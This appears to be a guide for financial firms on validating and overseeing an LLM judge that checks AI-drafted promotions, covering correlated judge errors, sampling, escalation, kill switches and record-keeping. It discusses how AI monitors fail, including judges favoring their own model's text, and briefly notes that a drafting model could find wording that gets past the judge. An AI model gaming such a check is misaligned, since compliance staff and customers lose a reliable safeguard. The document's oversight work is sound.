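A public benchmark can help a firm choose which models to try, but it can't replace the firm's own test. The hypothetical firm needs the judge's error rates on its own promotions, under its own rulebook, including on the kinds of violations its drafting model tends to produce.

### Whether a second judge catches what the first one missed

A second judge can reduce the 50 false passes by checking the 9,170 drafts that the first one passed. How many it catches depends on how often the two judges miss the same drafts. If the second judge also has a catch rate of 90% and its errors are independent of the first's, it catches 45 of the 50 and 5 remain. If it misses 60% of what the first missed, 30 remain.

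The second judge can have the same overall catch rate in both cases. In the worse case, it misses 30 of the 50 violations that the first judge missed and 20 of the 450 that the first judge caught, or 50 of 500 in total. Testing each judge separately would therefore never reveal the problem. The validator has to take the drafts the first judge got wrong and count how many the second also got wrong.

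Overlap also increases the review time needed for each extra violation caught. If the second judge has the same 4% false alarm rate and its false alarms are independent of the first judge's, it would wrongly flag about 365 of the 9,120 good drafts that the first judge passed. Clearing them at ten minutes each takes about 61 hours a month. That is under an hour and a half for each extra violation caught if the judges miss different violations, and about three hours if their misses overlap as above.

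Research on language models suggests that a firm shouldn't assume its judge model is independent. In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to evaluate news summaries written by people and by the same three models. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that human annotators considered equally good. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion.

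Those models are several generations old, and preferring a summary isn't the same as overlooking a missing risk warning. The finding still gives the validator something specific to test if the drafting model and the judge come from the same supplier. The validator can take 200 violations by the drafting model, have a person or an unrelated model write promotions with the same faults, and compare the judge's catch rates on the two sets. If the judge catches 90% of the violations in the comparison set but 80% of the drafting model's, the firm should expect 100 false passes a month instead of 50.

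Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the point from a model's own text to that of similar models. They measured similarity by how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. $\kappa_p$ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when agreement is perfect. On the invented firm's 500 violations, two independent judges with 90% catch rates would agree 82% of the time. The overlapping pair agrees on 430 catches and 30 misses, or 92%, which gives $\kappa_p = 0.10/0.18 \approx 0.56$. The overlapping pair leaves six times as many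 false passes as the independent pair, even though its higher agreement might look reassuring in a report.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports compatible results and covers more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture made more similar errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when their providers and architectures differed.

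The 60% leaderboard figure from Kim and colleagues is how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both had got wrong. The invented firm in the promotions example needs to know how often the second judge is wrong at all when the first one is. The 60% can't supply that number, because with only two possible verdicts, two judges that both miss a violation must give the same wrong answer. The research does establish that buying the second judge from another supplier is sensible but doesn't guarantee independence.

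The judges may share a checklist as well as training data. If the selection software has left the rule on risk warnings off that checklist, both judges will pass the bond promotion, however different they are. A second judge that uses a separate method of selecting rules, or that is asked, without a checklist, what a customer would understand, could be more useful than a better model with the same checklist. Under the American guidance on conventional models, assessing aggregate risk similarly includes looking for common assumptions, data or methods that could affect several models at once.

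Since 2024, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, has run a sandbox where banks can try out generative AI with its support. The second round of projects, announced in October 2025, included some that use AI to check AI. A supervisor running such a sandbox could compare many pairs of models on similar tasks and measure how often both models in a pair miss the same things, which would be hard for a firm with only two suppliers.

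### Correcting the pass rate for the judge's errors

Once the judge is in use, the firm sees its verdicts but doesn't know which of them are wrong. A monthly report that 91.7% of drafts passed therefore doesn't show what share of drafts complied. Epidemiologists had the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and Rogan and Gladen (1978) gave a correction in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. Flags come from violations the judge catches and from false alarms, so if $f$ is the share of drafts flagged and $a$ is the false-alarm rate,

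$$f = c\pi + a(1 - \pi) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{\pi} = \frac{f - a}{c - a}$$

With the invented figures, $\hat{\pi} = (0.083 - 0.04)/(0.90 - 0.04) = 0.05$, which recovers the 500 violations. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of correction to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their confidence intervals account for uncertainty in both the judge's measured error rates and the sample it judged.

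That second source of uncertainty can be large. The same 830 flags would imply about 390 violations if the true false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 4%, and about 610 if it were 3%.

The correction also assumes that the judge still performs as it did in the test. Suppose that flags fall to 700 the next month. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, the drafting model has improved and now produces about 350 violations, of which about 35 are false passes. But there may still be 500 violations, with the judge's catch rate down to 64% after an update. The judge would then catch 320 violations, miss 180 and raise the same 380 false alarms. Marketing would see 700 flags in both cases and would probably welcome the fall.

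To tell these cases apart, people have to read a fresh random sample that includes drafts the judge passed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine such a sample with a model's output. The firm takes the judge's flag rate across all drafts and adjusts it by the average difference between the people's verdicts and the judge's in the sample. If people read 1,000 drafts and find 50 violations where the judge flagged 83, the adjustment is minus 3.3 percentage points, and the estimate is again 5%. This works even if the judge has got worse since its test. At these error rates, though, the estimate is hardly more precise than counting the 50 violations, because the judge's many false alarms add noise. The method becomes more useful as the judge gets more accurate.

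### When the supplier changes the model

Under SS1/23, a firm should retest a model after any material change. The PRA expects the firm to run the old and new versions in parallel and compare both sets of output with actual outcomes. For a purchased model, the firm should satisfy itself that the model has been validated to the firm's own standards, and should monitor its performance on the firm's own cases. The supplier's published scores for a new version don't meet the monitoring expectation.

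The PRA's slides recommend tracking changes that are too small to count as material individually, because a series of them can take a model well away from the version the firm validated. Many firms had set no numerical limits on the time between checks. The PRA suggested that even six months, or 60,000 promotions at the invented firm, may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself.

A judge model is cheap to retest. The validator can keep a fixed set of several hundred drafts with known answers and run the judge on them whenever the supplier announces an update, and every night to catch unannounced changes. Two versions can behave differently even if their catch rates are the same. If the new version catches 30 violations that the old one missed, and misses 30 that the old one caught, the rate stays at 90%. But if all 30 new misses are drafts without risk warnings, the firm has a serious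 new problem that the rate doesn't show. The supplier changed the judge's underlying model two days before the "steady income" promotion, so nightly tests would have given the validator two chances to detect any fault the change had introduced.

The validator should hold the set and replace part of it regularly. If the people who tune the judge's instructions can see the set, they will end up tuning to it. The set also becomes outdated as products and rules change.

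The firm also needs a plan for a failed retest. The PRA suggests numerical triggers for revalidation, fallback models that the firm approves in advance and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. The invented firm has too many promotions for human reviewers to read them all, so they can't be the whole fallback. The firm could stay on the old version if the contract allows it, switch to another judge that the validator has already tested, or publish only unaltered master messages that people have approved. SR 26-2 says a bank may sometimes urgently need a conventional model that nobody has validated yet, and suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely in the meantime. The same approach would suit a new version of the judge if the supplier withdraws the old one at short notice.

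### What to ask for before approving the judge

The accountable person doesn't need to repeat the validator's work, but should see the following before the judge releases its first promotion:

1. The board's limit on false passes, with proof that the board set it before the test results came in. It is too easy to decide that 50 is acceptable after hearing that the answer is 50.
2. The number of violations in the test and the number missed, for each kind of rule. A report that gives only accuracy, or a catch rate based on 25 violations, should go back.
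3. The source of the correct answers, and how often the people who labelled the drafts agreed with one another.
4. Results for the whole chain, including the selection of rules. A judge that received the right checklist for every test draft has had an easier test than the job it will do.
5. The compliance officers' own results on the same drafts. If they catch 80% and the judge catches 90%, the case for the judge is strong.
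6. If there are two judges, the share of the first one's misses that the second one caught. With only 50 misses to count, a measured overlap of 60% could be out by about 14 percentage points either way.
7. The validator's opinion in the validator's own words, including any objection that the firm decided not to act on, and who made that decision.
8. The exact version tested, the notice the supplier must give before changing it, and the retest result that would stop automatic publication. If the supplier won't promise notice, the nightly test becomes a condition of approval, and somebody must have the authority to switch the judge off the same morning.

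## Making human sign-off and escalation work

A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person. The invented firm can require one for each promotion, for each promotion the judge model flags, for a sample of those it passes, or for the system as a whole. The signer vouches for something different in each case, and anyone who signs for more than they checked creates evidence against themselves. The reading times below assume six minutes a draft instead of the earlier ten, which suits a practised reader who has the fund's facts at hand.

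| What the person signs | What the signature can truthfully assert | Reading time a month |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft | I read this promotion and found no breach | 1,000 hours for 10,000 drafts |
| Every flagged draft | I read this draft and decided whether the judge was right to flag it | 83 hours for 830 drafts |
| A random sample of passes | I read these 600 drafts and found this many breaches, so the rate among all passes is probably below this figure | 60 hours for 600 drafts |
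| The system | I saw the test results for this version, accepted this expected number of false passes, and know who will stop it if the number rises | None |

If one reviewer with about 155 working hours a month has to sign all 10,000 drafts, each draft gets 56 seconds, which is too little time for the signature to reflect a real review. Signing only the flagged drafts is manageable, but it leaves out the 9,170 passes, which include all 50 false passes the firm expects based on the validator's test. Signing for the system covers every promotion but doesn't confirm that any particular one complies. The firm probably needs compliance staff to sign for the flagged drafts and the sample, and a senior manager to sign for the system.

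### Doubts about the human in the loop

Regulators and firms often call the first arrangement a "human in the loop". In its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, defines the term as human approval of all decisions made by AI. Officials had begun to doubt the idea in public by then. On 21 May, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

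Some of the reasons appear in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February. The consortium's members come from banks, technology companies and academia, and they speak for themselves, so the minutes don't set out Bank policy. One member thought that as firms use more AI, the number and types of errors may become hard to detect, and that firms may have to monitor individual components of a system in real time. Others noted that AI agents may act too fast for traditional escalation. According to the minutes of the next meeting, in June, members suggested war games as an alternative where human review is impractical. In a war game, a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected inputs to see how the system responds.

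Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference on 29 June that firms probably can't count on a person to oversee everything an agent does, and that finance may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability, Computer Weekly reports. She was concerned partly about the pace of change. In the published speech, *Agents of change* (2026), she said the length of software task the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024.

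Other regulators are pressing firms to keep people involved. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure human bankers adequately oversee work that AI increasingly handles, including repetitive back-office tasks. Firms seem to agree, at least about cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow reports that they told the FCA human oversight remains critical even as they automate more of that work. Turner's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB kept human oversight among the 12 voluntary practices in its final report of 15 October.

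The two camps disagree less than the headlines suggest. Breeden objected to human approval of *all* actions, and few defenders of human oversight would insist on that for 10,000 marketing messages. But overall accountability can't replace reading. If nobody reads any of the judge's passes, the accountable manager has only the models' output to rely on, and the firm has no way to discover a fault that both models share. The better argument for human readers is that their mistakes are likely to differ from the judge's.

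Whether human reviewers do any good depends on how the firm sets up their job. The Financial Stability Board calls oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A compliance officer who can block any promotion but whose bonus depends on drafts cleared per hour has the ability and authority but not the incentive.

### How people handle a machine's verdict

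People occasionally give up correct answers when a machine recommends a different one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants made their own identification with the help of a guide, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the public switched to incorrect advice in 9% of trials (143 times) and cadets in 3.9% (20 times).

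Suppose a compliance officer reads all 50 false passes and identifies 40 as non-compliant before learning that the judge passed them. At the public's rate of switching, the officer would then abandon three or four of those 40 correct answers. That loss is tolerable, but the experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong information. An officer who overlooks a missing risk warning because the judge didn't flag it makes an error of omission, which is probably more common with false passes. The participants had also committed to an answer first. An officer who sees "complies" at the top of the screen before reading has no earlier answer to defend, so I would expect more misses.

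Studies of courts show that people can also give algorithmic advice too little weight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive such advice, reports a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, advice made people more accurate than a control group, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. In a study of real judges, the judges followed a pretrial risk score's recommendations 70% of the time when they received them.

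Whether a 30% override rate is good depends on whether the overrides were right. Some judges in the review did better than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and others did worse. Giving a statistical model additional information made it more accurate at predicting the better judges' decisions and less accurate at predicting the worse judges' decisions. This suggests that good overrides draw on relevant facts the algorithm lacks. For the invented firm, those facts might include recent complaints or what customers misunderstood about the last bond fund.

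Override rates also need a benchmark, which the validator's test provides. An officer who judged every case correctly would overturn 46% of the flags, since 380 of the 830 are false alarms, and about 0.5% of the 9,170 passes. An officer who overturns only 2% of the flags is almost certainly approving the judge's work without reading it, but one who overturns 2% of the passes may be too strict.

Explanations help less than firms tend to hope. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), from a collaboration with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, cites an article whose title states that explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", meaning that even with explanations, a person and a machine together seldom beat the better of the two. Explanations may still serve narrower purposes such as fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision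 Making* (2026) reports this benefit in an experiment on parole decisions. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which also counts agreement with good advice. To measure automation bias, the invented firm should count only agreement with wrong verdicts.

The most useful explanation is one the officer can check quickly. For each item on the checklist, the judge could quote the words in the draft that satisfy it. If the risk warning is missing, the officer sees a blank or an irrelevant quotation. Quotations wouldn't have helped with the "steady income" promotion, because the rule on risk warnings wasn't on the checklist. So the officer also needs to read the promotion as a customer would.

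### Setting up the review

The firm can hide the judge's verdict until the officer has read the draft and recorded a decision. Flagged drafts and sampled passes would share one queue, because a queue containing only passes would reveal the verdict. After deciding, the officer sees the verdict and the judge's reasons and may change the decision. Software logs the officer's first and final decisions. This copies the order of events in the West Point experiment, and it lets the firm count how often its officers abandon a correct answer after seeing the verdict.

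Mixing the two also reduces boredom. Only one passed draft in 183 breaks a rule, so an officer who read nothing but passed drafts, at six minutes each, would find a violation about once every 18 hours. In the mixed queue, nearly a third of the drafts break a rule.

To measure how well officers catch violations, the validator can add 20 drafts a month with known violations that resemble the judge's past misses. Reading them takes two hours. The software must block these drafts from publication whatever the officer decides. Six months of testing produces 120 results, enough to tell whether officers catch about 90% or about 70%, and to compare busy days with quiet ones and the first hour of a shift with the last. The Financial Stability Board similarly recommends rewarding the quality of oversight decisions and investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

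Officers can also lose the skill they need. Turner lists deskilling among the risks the FSB identified, and a department that reads 1,430 promotions a month instead of 10,000 will get less practice. A slow fall in the share of planted drafts that officers catch would reveal the loss of skill.

### What a sample can establish

Reviewing 1% of the passes sounds diligent, but it is more likely than not to miss the problem entirely. The sample would contain 92 drafts, and each of the 50 false passes has about a 1% chance of being among them. The chance that the sample contains none is

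$$P(\text{none}) \approx \left(1 - \frac{92}{9170}\right)^{50} \approx 0.60$$

In six months out of ten, then, the officer would truthfully report a clean sample while 50 rule-breaking promotions went out.

To find a better sample size, the firm can start from the claim it wants to make. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of passes break a rule. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of drawing $n$ drafts without a violation would be $0.995^n$, and the firm needs that chance to be 5% or less:

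$$0.995^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq 598$$

About 600 clean drafts would therefore support the claim. The judge's actual rate is 50 in 9,170, or 0.55%, so the firm should fail this test. It usually would, because a sample of 600 has only about a 3% chance of being entirely clean.

Even a good judge will also often fail this test. If an improved model let through only 18 false passes a month, or 0.2%, a sample of 600 drafts would still contain at least one about 70% of the time. One violation doesn't disprove the claim, but the firm then needs a larger sample to support it, about 950 drafts if they contain one violation or 1,550 if they contain three. The firm should set the sample size beforehand, because an officer who keeps reading until the numbers look good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

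These calculations assume that the officer notices every violation. If tests with planted drafts show that officers catch only 80% of violations, a clean sample of 600 supports a limit of about 0.63% instead of 0.5%. The firm would then need about 750 clean drafts to support the 0.5% limit.

Reading the 830 flags takes 83 hours a month and reading the sample of 600 takes 60. The total of 143 hours is most of one full-time reviewer's monthly hours. At ten minutes a draft, the total rises to 238 hours. Both totals are far below the time needed to read everything, and a firm that publishes on this scale would struggle to call either unreasonable.

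Sampling measures the problem but does little to fix it. On average, the 600 drafts contain three of the 50 false passes, and the other 47 go out. To catch more of them, officers should also read the passes with the lowest scores. They must keep those results separate from the random sample, because drafts chosen because they look doubtful will make the judge seem worse than it is. A random sample also reveals little about small product lines. If a new fund accounts for 300 of the month's passes, only about 20 of them will be in the sample.

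### What should trigger escalation

Monthly sampling is too slow for a fault that appears overnight, so the firm also needs escalation rules that pass a case or a fault to someone with more authority, on a set trigger and within a set time. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reads the Mills Review as calling for robust escalation mechanisms and for compliance staff who can challenge AI-enabled work. Its summary also stresses continuous monitoring of outcomes. The consortium's June minutes describe four steps for handling a failure: identify its type, detect it from observable signals, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance.

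The invented firm could use the following triggers.

| Trigger | Response and time limit | How it fails | What reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges disagree | A compliance officer reads the draft within two working days; otherwise it does not go out | Both judges miss the same violation | The random sample contains violations that both judges passed |
| The judge's score is low | The same | The judge is confident and wrong, or someone lowers the threshold to shorten the queue | Violations with high scores; threshold changes that follow a backlog |
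| A new product | An officer reads the first 100 promotions before release | Marketing treats the product as a variant of an old one | Unfamiliar fund names among routine passes |
| A jump in the pass rate | The model's owner tells the validator the same day, and the validator reads extra passes within two days | The rate creeps up too slowly to cross the line | A comparison with the rate at validation, instead of last week's |
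| A model update | The validator runs the fixed test set before the next release | The supplier doesn't announce the update | A change in the nightly test results |

The time limits matter less than what happens when they run out. If unread drafts go out after two days, a backlog turns human review into automatic approval without anyone deciding it should. A second judge makes a backlog more likely. If the two judges' errors are independent, the second would flag about 410 of the first judge's passes, adding 41 hours of reading and bringing the monthly total to 184 hours, which is more than one reviewer can do.

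Finding no violations in a hundred promotions for a new product supports only a claim that the violation rate is below 3%. The officer should therefore choose promotions that cover different kinds of message, and the firm should keep sampling the product more heavily afterwards.

The trigger for a jump in the pass rate needs a numerical threshold. The firm checks about 2,500 drafts a week and should expect about 208 flags. If it investigates whenever there are fewer than 180 flags, chance alone will set off the trigger in about one week in fifty. If an update cuts the judge's catch rate to 64%, which means 180 false passes a month, flags average 175 a week and the trigger goes off in about two weeks out of three. Real flag counts would vary more because many promotions are variants of one message and tend to pass or fail together.

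The weekly sample provides a second signal. In a normal week, fewer than one of the 150 sampled passes should break a rule, on average. Three or more would break a rule in about one normal week in twenty, but in more than half of the weeks after the bad update.

### Who may stop publication

Halting automatic publication should be easier than restarting it. The compliance officer on duty, the validator and the model's owner should each be able to halt it without asking marketing. Only the head of compliance should be able to restart it, after the validator has confirmed the repair. An unnecessary stop delays about 500 promotions a day. Failing to stop the degraded judge lets through about nine rule-breaking promotions a day instead of two or three, and each may reach 40,000 customers.

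Stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. Members of the Bank's consortium gave the example of a kill switch that shuts off one system and impedes payments across the financial system. The invented firm faces a similar but smaller risk. If the judge also checks service messages, halting it could delay a notice that a fund has suspended withdrawals. The firm should list everything that depends on the judge and decide beforehand what people will release by hand. The Financial Stability Board describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to human operation. The firm could first pause promotions for one product, then all new wording, then everything except master messages that people have approved.

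Staff may have the authority to stop publication but be unable to use it in practice. If nobody has used the switch in a year of frequent supplier updates, either the judge has been unusually stable or staff are afraid to use it. A rehearsal every few months shows whether the switch works and how many promotions go out between the order and the halt. Staff also need to feel that the decision is theirs. An article on Mondaq notes that, thanks to a firm's culture, people have often caught what a process missed, and that this depends on their moral courage, critical judgement and sense of ownership. A junior analyst who is blamed for lost sales after stopping publication for a false alarm is unlikely to do it again, and colleagues who see this may hesitate too.

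### Who tells the regulator

The FCA's Principle 11 requires a firm to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to be told, and FCA rules require immediate notice of a significant breach. The duty falls on the firm, but senior managers also have a personal duty to disclose under the conduct rules. Each manager might assume that a colleague has already told the FCA.

The invented firm should give the job of notifying the FCA to the head of compliance, with a named deputy, and not let marketing delay it. Whenever someone stops publication because of a suspected breach, the head of compliance should decide by the end of the next working day whether to notify the FCA, and record the reasons for the decision. That deadline is for doubtful cases. If the firm knows that a seriously misleading promotion has reached thousands of customers, it should notify the FCA without waiting for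 the validator to find the cause.

This arrangement fails when people treat a breach as a technical fault. The model's owner fixes the checklist, restarts the service with a colleague's informal approval and closes the ticket, and the head of compliance never hears that customers received the promotion. Comparing the engineering and compliance logs each month would reveal such cases, because every stop or emergency repair in the engineering log should have a decision about notification in the compliance log.

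## Keeping the evidence regulators ask for

If the FCA or FINRA asks about a misleading promotion two years after it went out, the manager who approved the judge model may have left, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that passed the promotion. The firm would then have only its records to rely on. A regulator can penalise a firm for lacking a record that a binding rule requires, even if the promotion was fair. Most of what regulators have written about AI records, though, is guidance or descriptions of practices they have observed at other firms. A firm that ignores this material has usually broken no rule, but it may be unable to show that its controls worked.

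### What FINRA has asked for

FINRA has gone into the most detail. Its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) suggests that firms monitor their generative AI prompts and responses. This may include storing logs of both, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people regularly check the output for errors or bias. The law firm Debevoise, in its summary *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), describes this as significantly more specific than what FINRA wrote a year earlier.

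FINRA introduces the list as things firms "may want to consider". According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways from FINRA’s 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the report creates no new legal obligations but is clearly a roadmap for examinations and enforcement. Archive Intel's *What FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Means for AI and Recordkeeping* argues that many commentators have read too much into the sentence about logs, which is about how a firm governs its AI and does not extend the record-keeping rules. Archive Intel sells archiving software and would gain from the broader reading, so its caution carries some weight. It adds that FINRA is firmer about chatbots that talk to investors, because existing rules require firms to supervise and keep those conversations.

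The same report's findings on monitoring for market manipulation don't involve generative AI, but they may be a better guide to what an examiner would criticise. Brokers use software to search trades for signs of manipulation, and people review the alerts. FINRA found firms that had set thresholds too high or too low to identify meaningful activity, or had not reassessed them as the business changed. Some had not named the individuals responsible for monitoring, and some had not documented what reviewers concluded about an alert. Examiners found these failings under existing rules. A brokerage that can't explain why its judge model releases promotions at a score of 0.75 would have much the same problem.

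In January 2026, FINRA followed the report with *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note on AI agents by its chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert. He lists the kinds of agent that firms are exploring, including some that monitor alerts for market manipulation or money laundering. He warns that agents may lack the transparency that ordinary supervision relies on, and that complicated, multi-step tasks can make an outcome hard to trace. The note describes observed practice and, according to its disclaimer, creates no new requirements or interpretations.

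FINRA published its 2027 oversight report on 7 December 2026. Almazora reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA again raised the concern that agents can be audited only to a limited extent. It suggested keeping detailed activity logs and giving agents no access to systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts.

### Whether a prompt or a verdict is a record

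The binding American rule, SEC Rule 17a-4, is older and vaguer. It requires brokers to preserve communications relating to their "business as such", including internal memoranda and "any approvals thereof", generally for at least three years. Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out the arguments on whether this covers employees' prompts to a language model and its responses. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has settled the question.

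The argument against treating prompts as communications is that they resemble search queries or spreadsheet commands, which firms generally don't treat that way. But an exchange with a chatbot reads like correspondence, and it goes to an outside company whose staff may see some of it. FINRA already treats a chatbot's messages to investors as the firm's own communications. Diamond and Sheridan add that the exchange can be the best evidence of how carefully somebody worked. In their example, a compliance officer asks ChatGPT to draft a supervisory procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the responses, and FINRA later finds gaps in the procedure. An officer who uses a chatbot to help write the judge model's instructions runs the same risk.

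At the invented firm's American brokerage, most of the traffic runs between two models, which weakens the case for calling it communication. The case for treating the verdict as a record is stronger, because a finding of "complies" that releases a message closely resembles an approval of it. The case is weakest for rejected drafts, since no customer received them and nobody approved them. They are still worth keeping, because they could show that the drafting model had found wording that gets past the judge.

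A brokerage might argue that compliance work falls outside its "business as such", but Arete Wealth Management lost a similar argument in February 2026 about text messages, some of them on compliance matters. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC is unlikely to bring expensive cases over AI prompts under the current administration. That reassurance is limited, because a brokerage would have to keep a record made in December 2026 until December 2029, almost a year into the next presidential term.

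FINRA's Rule 2210 is much clearer about the finished promotion. The brokerage must keep a copy with the dates of use, the name of the registered principal who approved it and the date of approval. If no principal approved it before use, the record must include the name of the person who prepared or distributed it, so a log that lists only two models doesn't meet the rule.

Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) reports that firms are moving towards treating prompts and outputs as business records. He advises them to preserve version histories and audit trails for any AI they use in supervision, which would include a judge model. Investment advisers must keep records longer than brokers. The period is five years, with the first two in a readily accessible place, according to InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026). *Modernizing Communications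 and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers*, a proposal from SIFMA, the industry's trade association, would set a three-year period for everyone and narrow the definition of what firms must keep. Until the SEC agrees, a group with both kinds of business would do best to keep everything for five years.

### What the FCA has asked for

The FCA's conduct of business rules require a firm to make an adequate record of each promotion it communicates and to keep it for at least three years, or longer for some products, such as pensions. Under FCA guidance, the firm should also consider recording why it was satisfied that the promotion complied. A short note was enough when a compliance officer read every promotion. The invented firm is now satisfied with most of its promotions because a judge model scored them above a threshold the firm had tested, so its explanation is incomplete unless it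 also describes the test.

None of this mentions AI. The FCA addressed AI directly on 19 October 2026, when it published examples of good practice and areas for improvement. It drew these from its supervision, its discussions with the industry and the programmes in which it helps firms try out AI, and amended them on 1 December. An account by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

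Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, and that governance was lagging behind deployment. The invented firm's evidence against such criticism would be its monthly sampling results, a statement of responsibilities that mentions automated clearance, and its nightly test log.

The examples are meant to help firms apply existing rules and do not add new ones. Latham & Watkins still expects supervisors to scrutinize AI more closely. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the good and poor practices, and to be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations.

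Rundle, the lawyer who criticised the examples in November, found that they did little to clarify those expectations. Before publication, the law firm Ropes & Gray had hoped for more, describing the coming document as the FCA's expected practical benchmark. Latham & Watkins treated the examples as specific enough to draw up a list of action points, which partly answers Rundle's criticism. But Rundle has a point about examples in general. An example of poor monitoring can show a manager that a system needs regular checks without showing whether checking 100 promotions a month is enough or 600 are needed.

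The examples may still matter in a case against a manager, because the FCA considers what a manager ought to have known. A head of compliance who approves a judge model in 2027 will find it hard to claim that nobody had warned of unclear accountability, though one who approved it in September 2026 has a better excuse, which will weaken with time. The firm should save a dated copy of the FCA's page each time it relies on the page, since the text has already changed once.

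| Record | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Communications and approvals of them | SEC Rule 17a-4 | Binding rule; unsettled for prompts and verdicts |
| Retail promotions, with dates and the approver's name | FINRA Rule 2210 | Binding rule |
| Chatbot conversations with investors | FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance on how binding rules apply |
| Logs of prompts and outputs, and model versions | FINRA's 2026 report | Guidance |
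| Detailed logs of an agent's activity | FINRA's 2027 report, as reported by Almazora | Guidance |
| Prompts and outputs kept as business records by default | Saurack | Observed practice, and lawyers' advice |
| An adequate record of each UK promotion | FCA conduct of business rules | Binding rule |
| Why the firm thought the promotion complied | FCA guidance on those rules | Guidance |
| Evidence of governance and accountability for AI | FCA's October examples | Observed practice, good and poor |

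### The file for one verdict

The invented firm could cover most of the items in this table with one record per promotion, which software creates when the judge returns its verdict. The record below is for the bond promotion that offered "steady income", assuming it went out on 9 July.

| Item | Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The exact text sent, and any earlier versions the judge rejected | What customers read, and how many attempts it took |
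| Prompt | 80 words, friendly tone, for customers with a lot of cash; facts about the fund attached | Whether marketing supplied the risk of loss |
| Rule version | Rulebook 14, and the checklist that the selection software produced | Whether the judge received the rule on risk warnings |
| Drafting model | Version and instructions | Whether a recent change made omissions more likely |
| Judge model | The supplier's version of 7 July, with instructions and settings | Whether the validator had tested this version |
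| Score and threshold | 0.96 against 0.75 | Whether the case was close |
| Reason given | "The promotion explains the fund's aim clearly and states its fee." | What the judge wrote at the time |
| Human action | None | Whether anyone read it |
| Time | Verdict at 10:42, sent at 10:43 | Which versions and warnings were current |
| Name | Released under the approval that the head of compliance signed on 3 March | Who authorised release without a reader |

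The checklist is the easiest item to forget. If the software left a rule on risk warnings off the checklist, and the log recorded only the rulebook's version, an investigator would see that the firm had the rule and might conclude that the judge had overlooked it. The checklist shows that the judge never received the rule. If the software also logs how it ranked the rules it left out, the investigator can tell how far below the cutoff this one fell.

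The record for each promotion can name the head of compliance by pointing to her signed approval of the system. Listing her as the "reviewer" would create a false record that she read the promotion, while leaving that field empty would leave the firm with no record of who allowed promotions to go out unread.

The firm needs to keep the log because it may not be able to reproduce the verdict after a complaint. The judge version may be gone, and its verdicts can vary from run to run. If the version is still available, rerunning it can show whether the error was consistent. If the judge passes the bond promotion in 98 of 100 runs, it consistently misses the problem, at least with that checklist. If it passes the promotion in 40 of 100, the original verdict was partly luck, and retries are a concern. A draft with a 40% chance of passing has a 78% chance of getting through at least once in three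 independent attempts, so the record includes the rejected versions.

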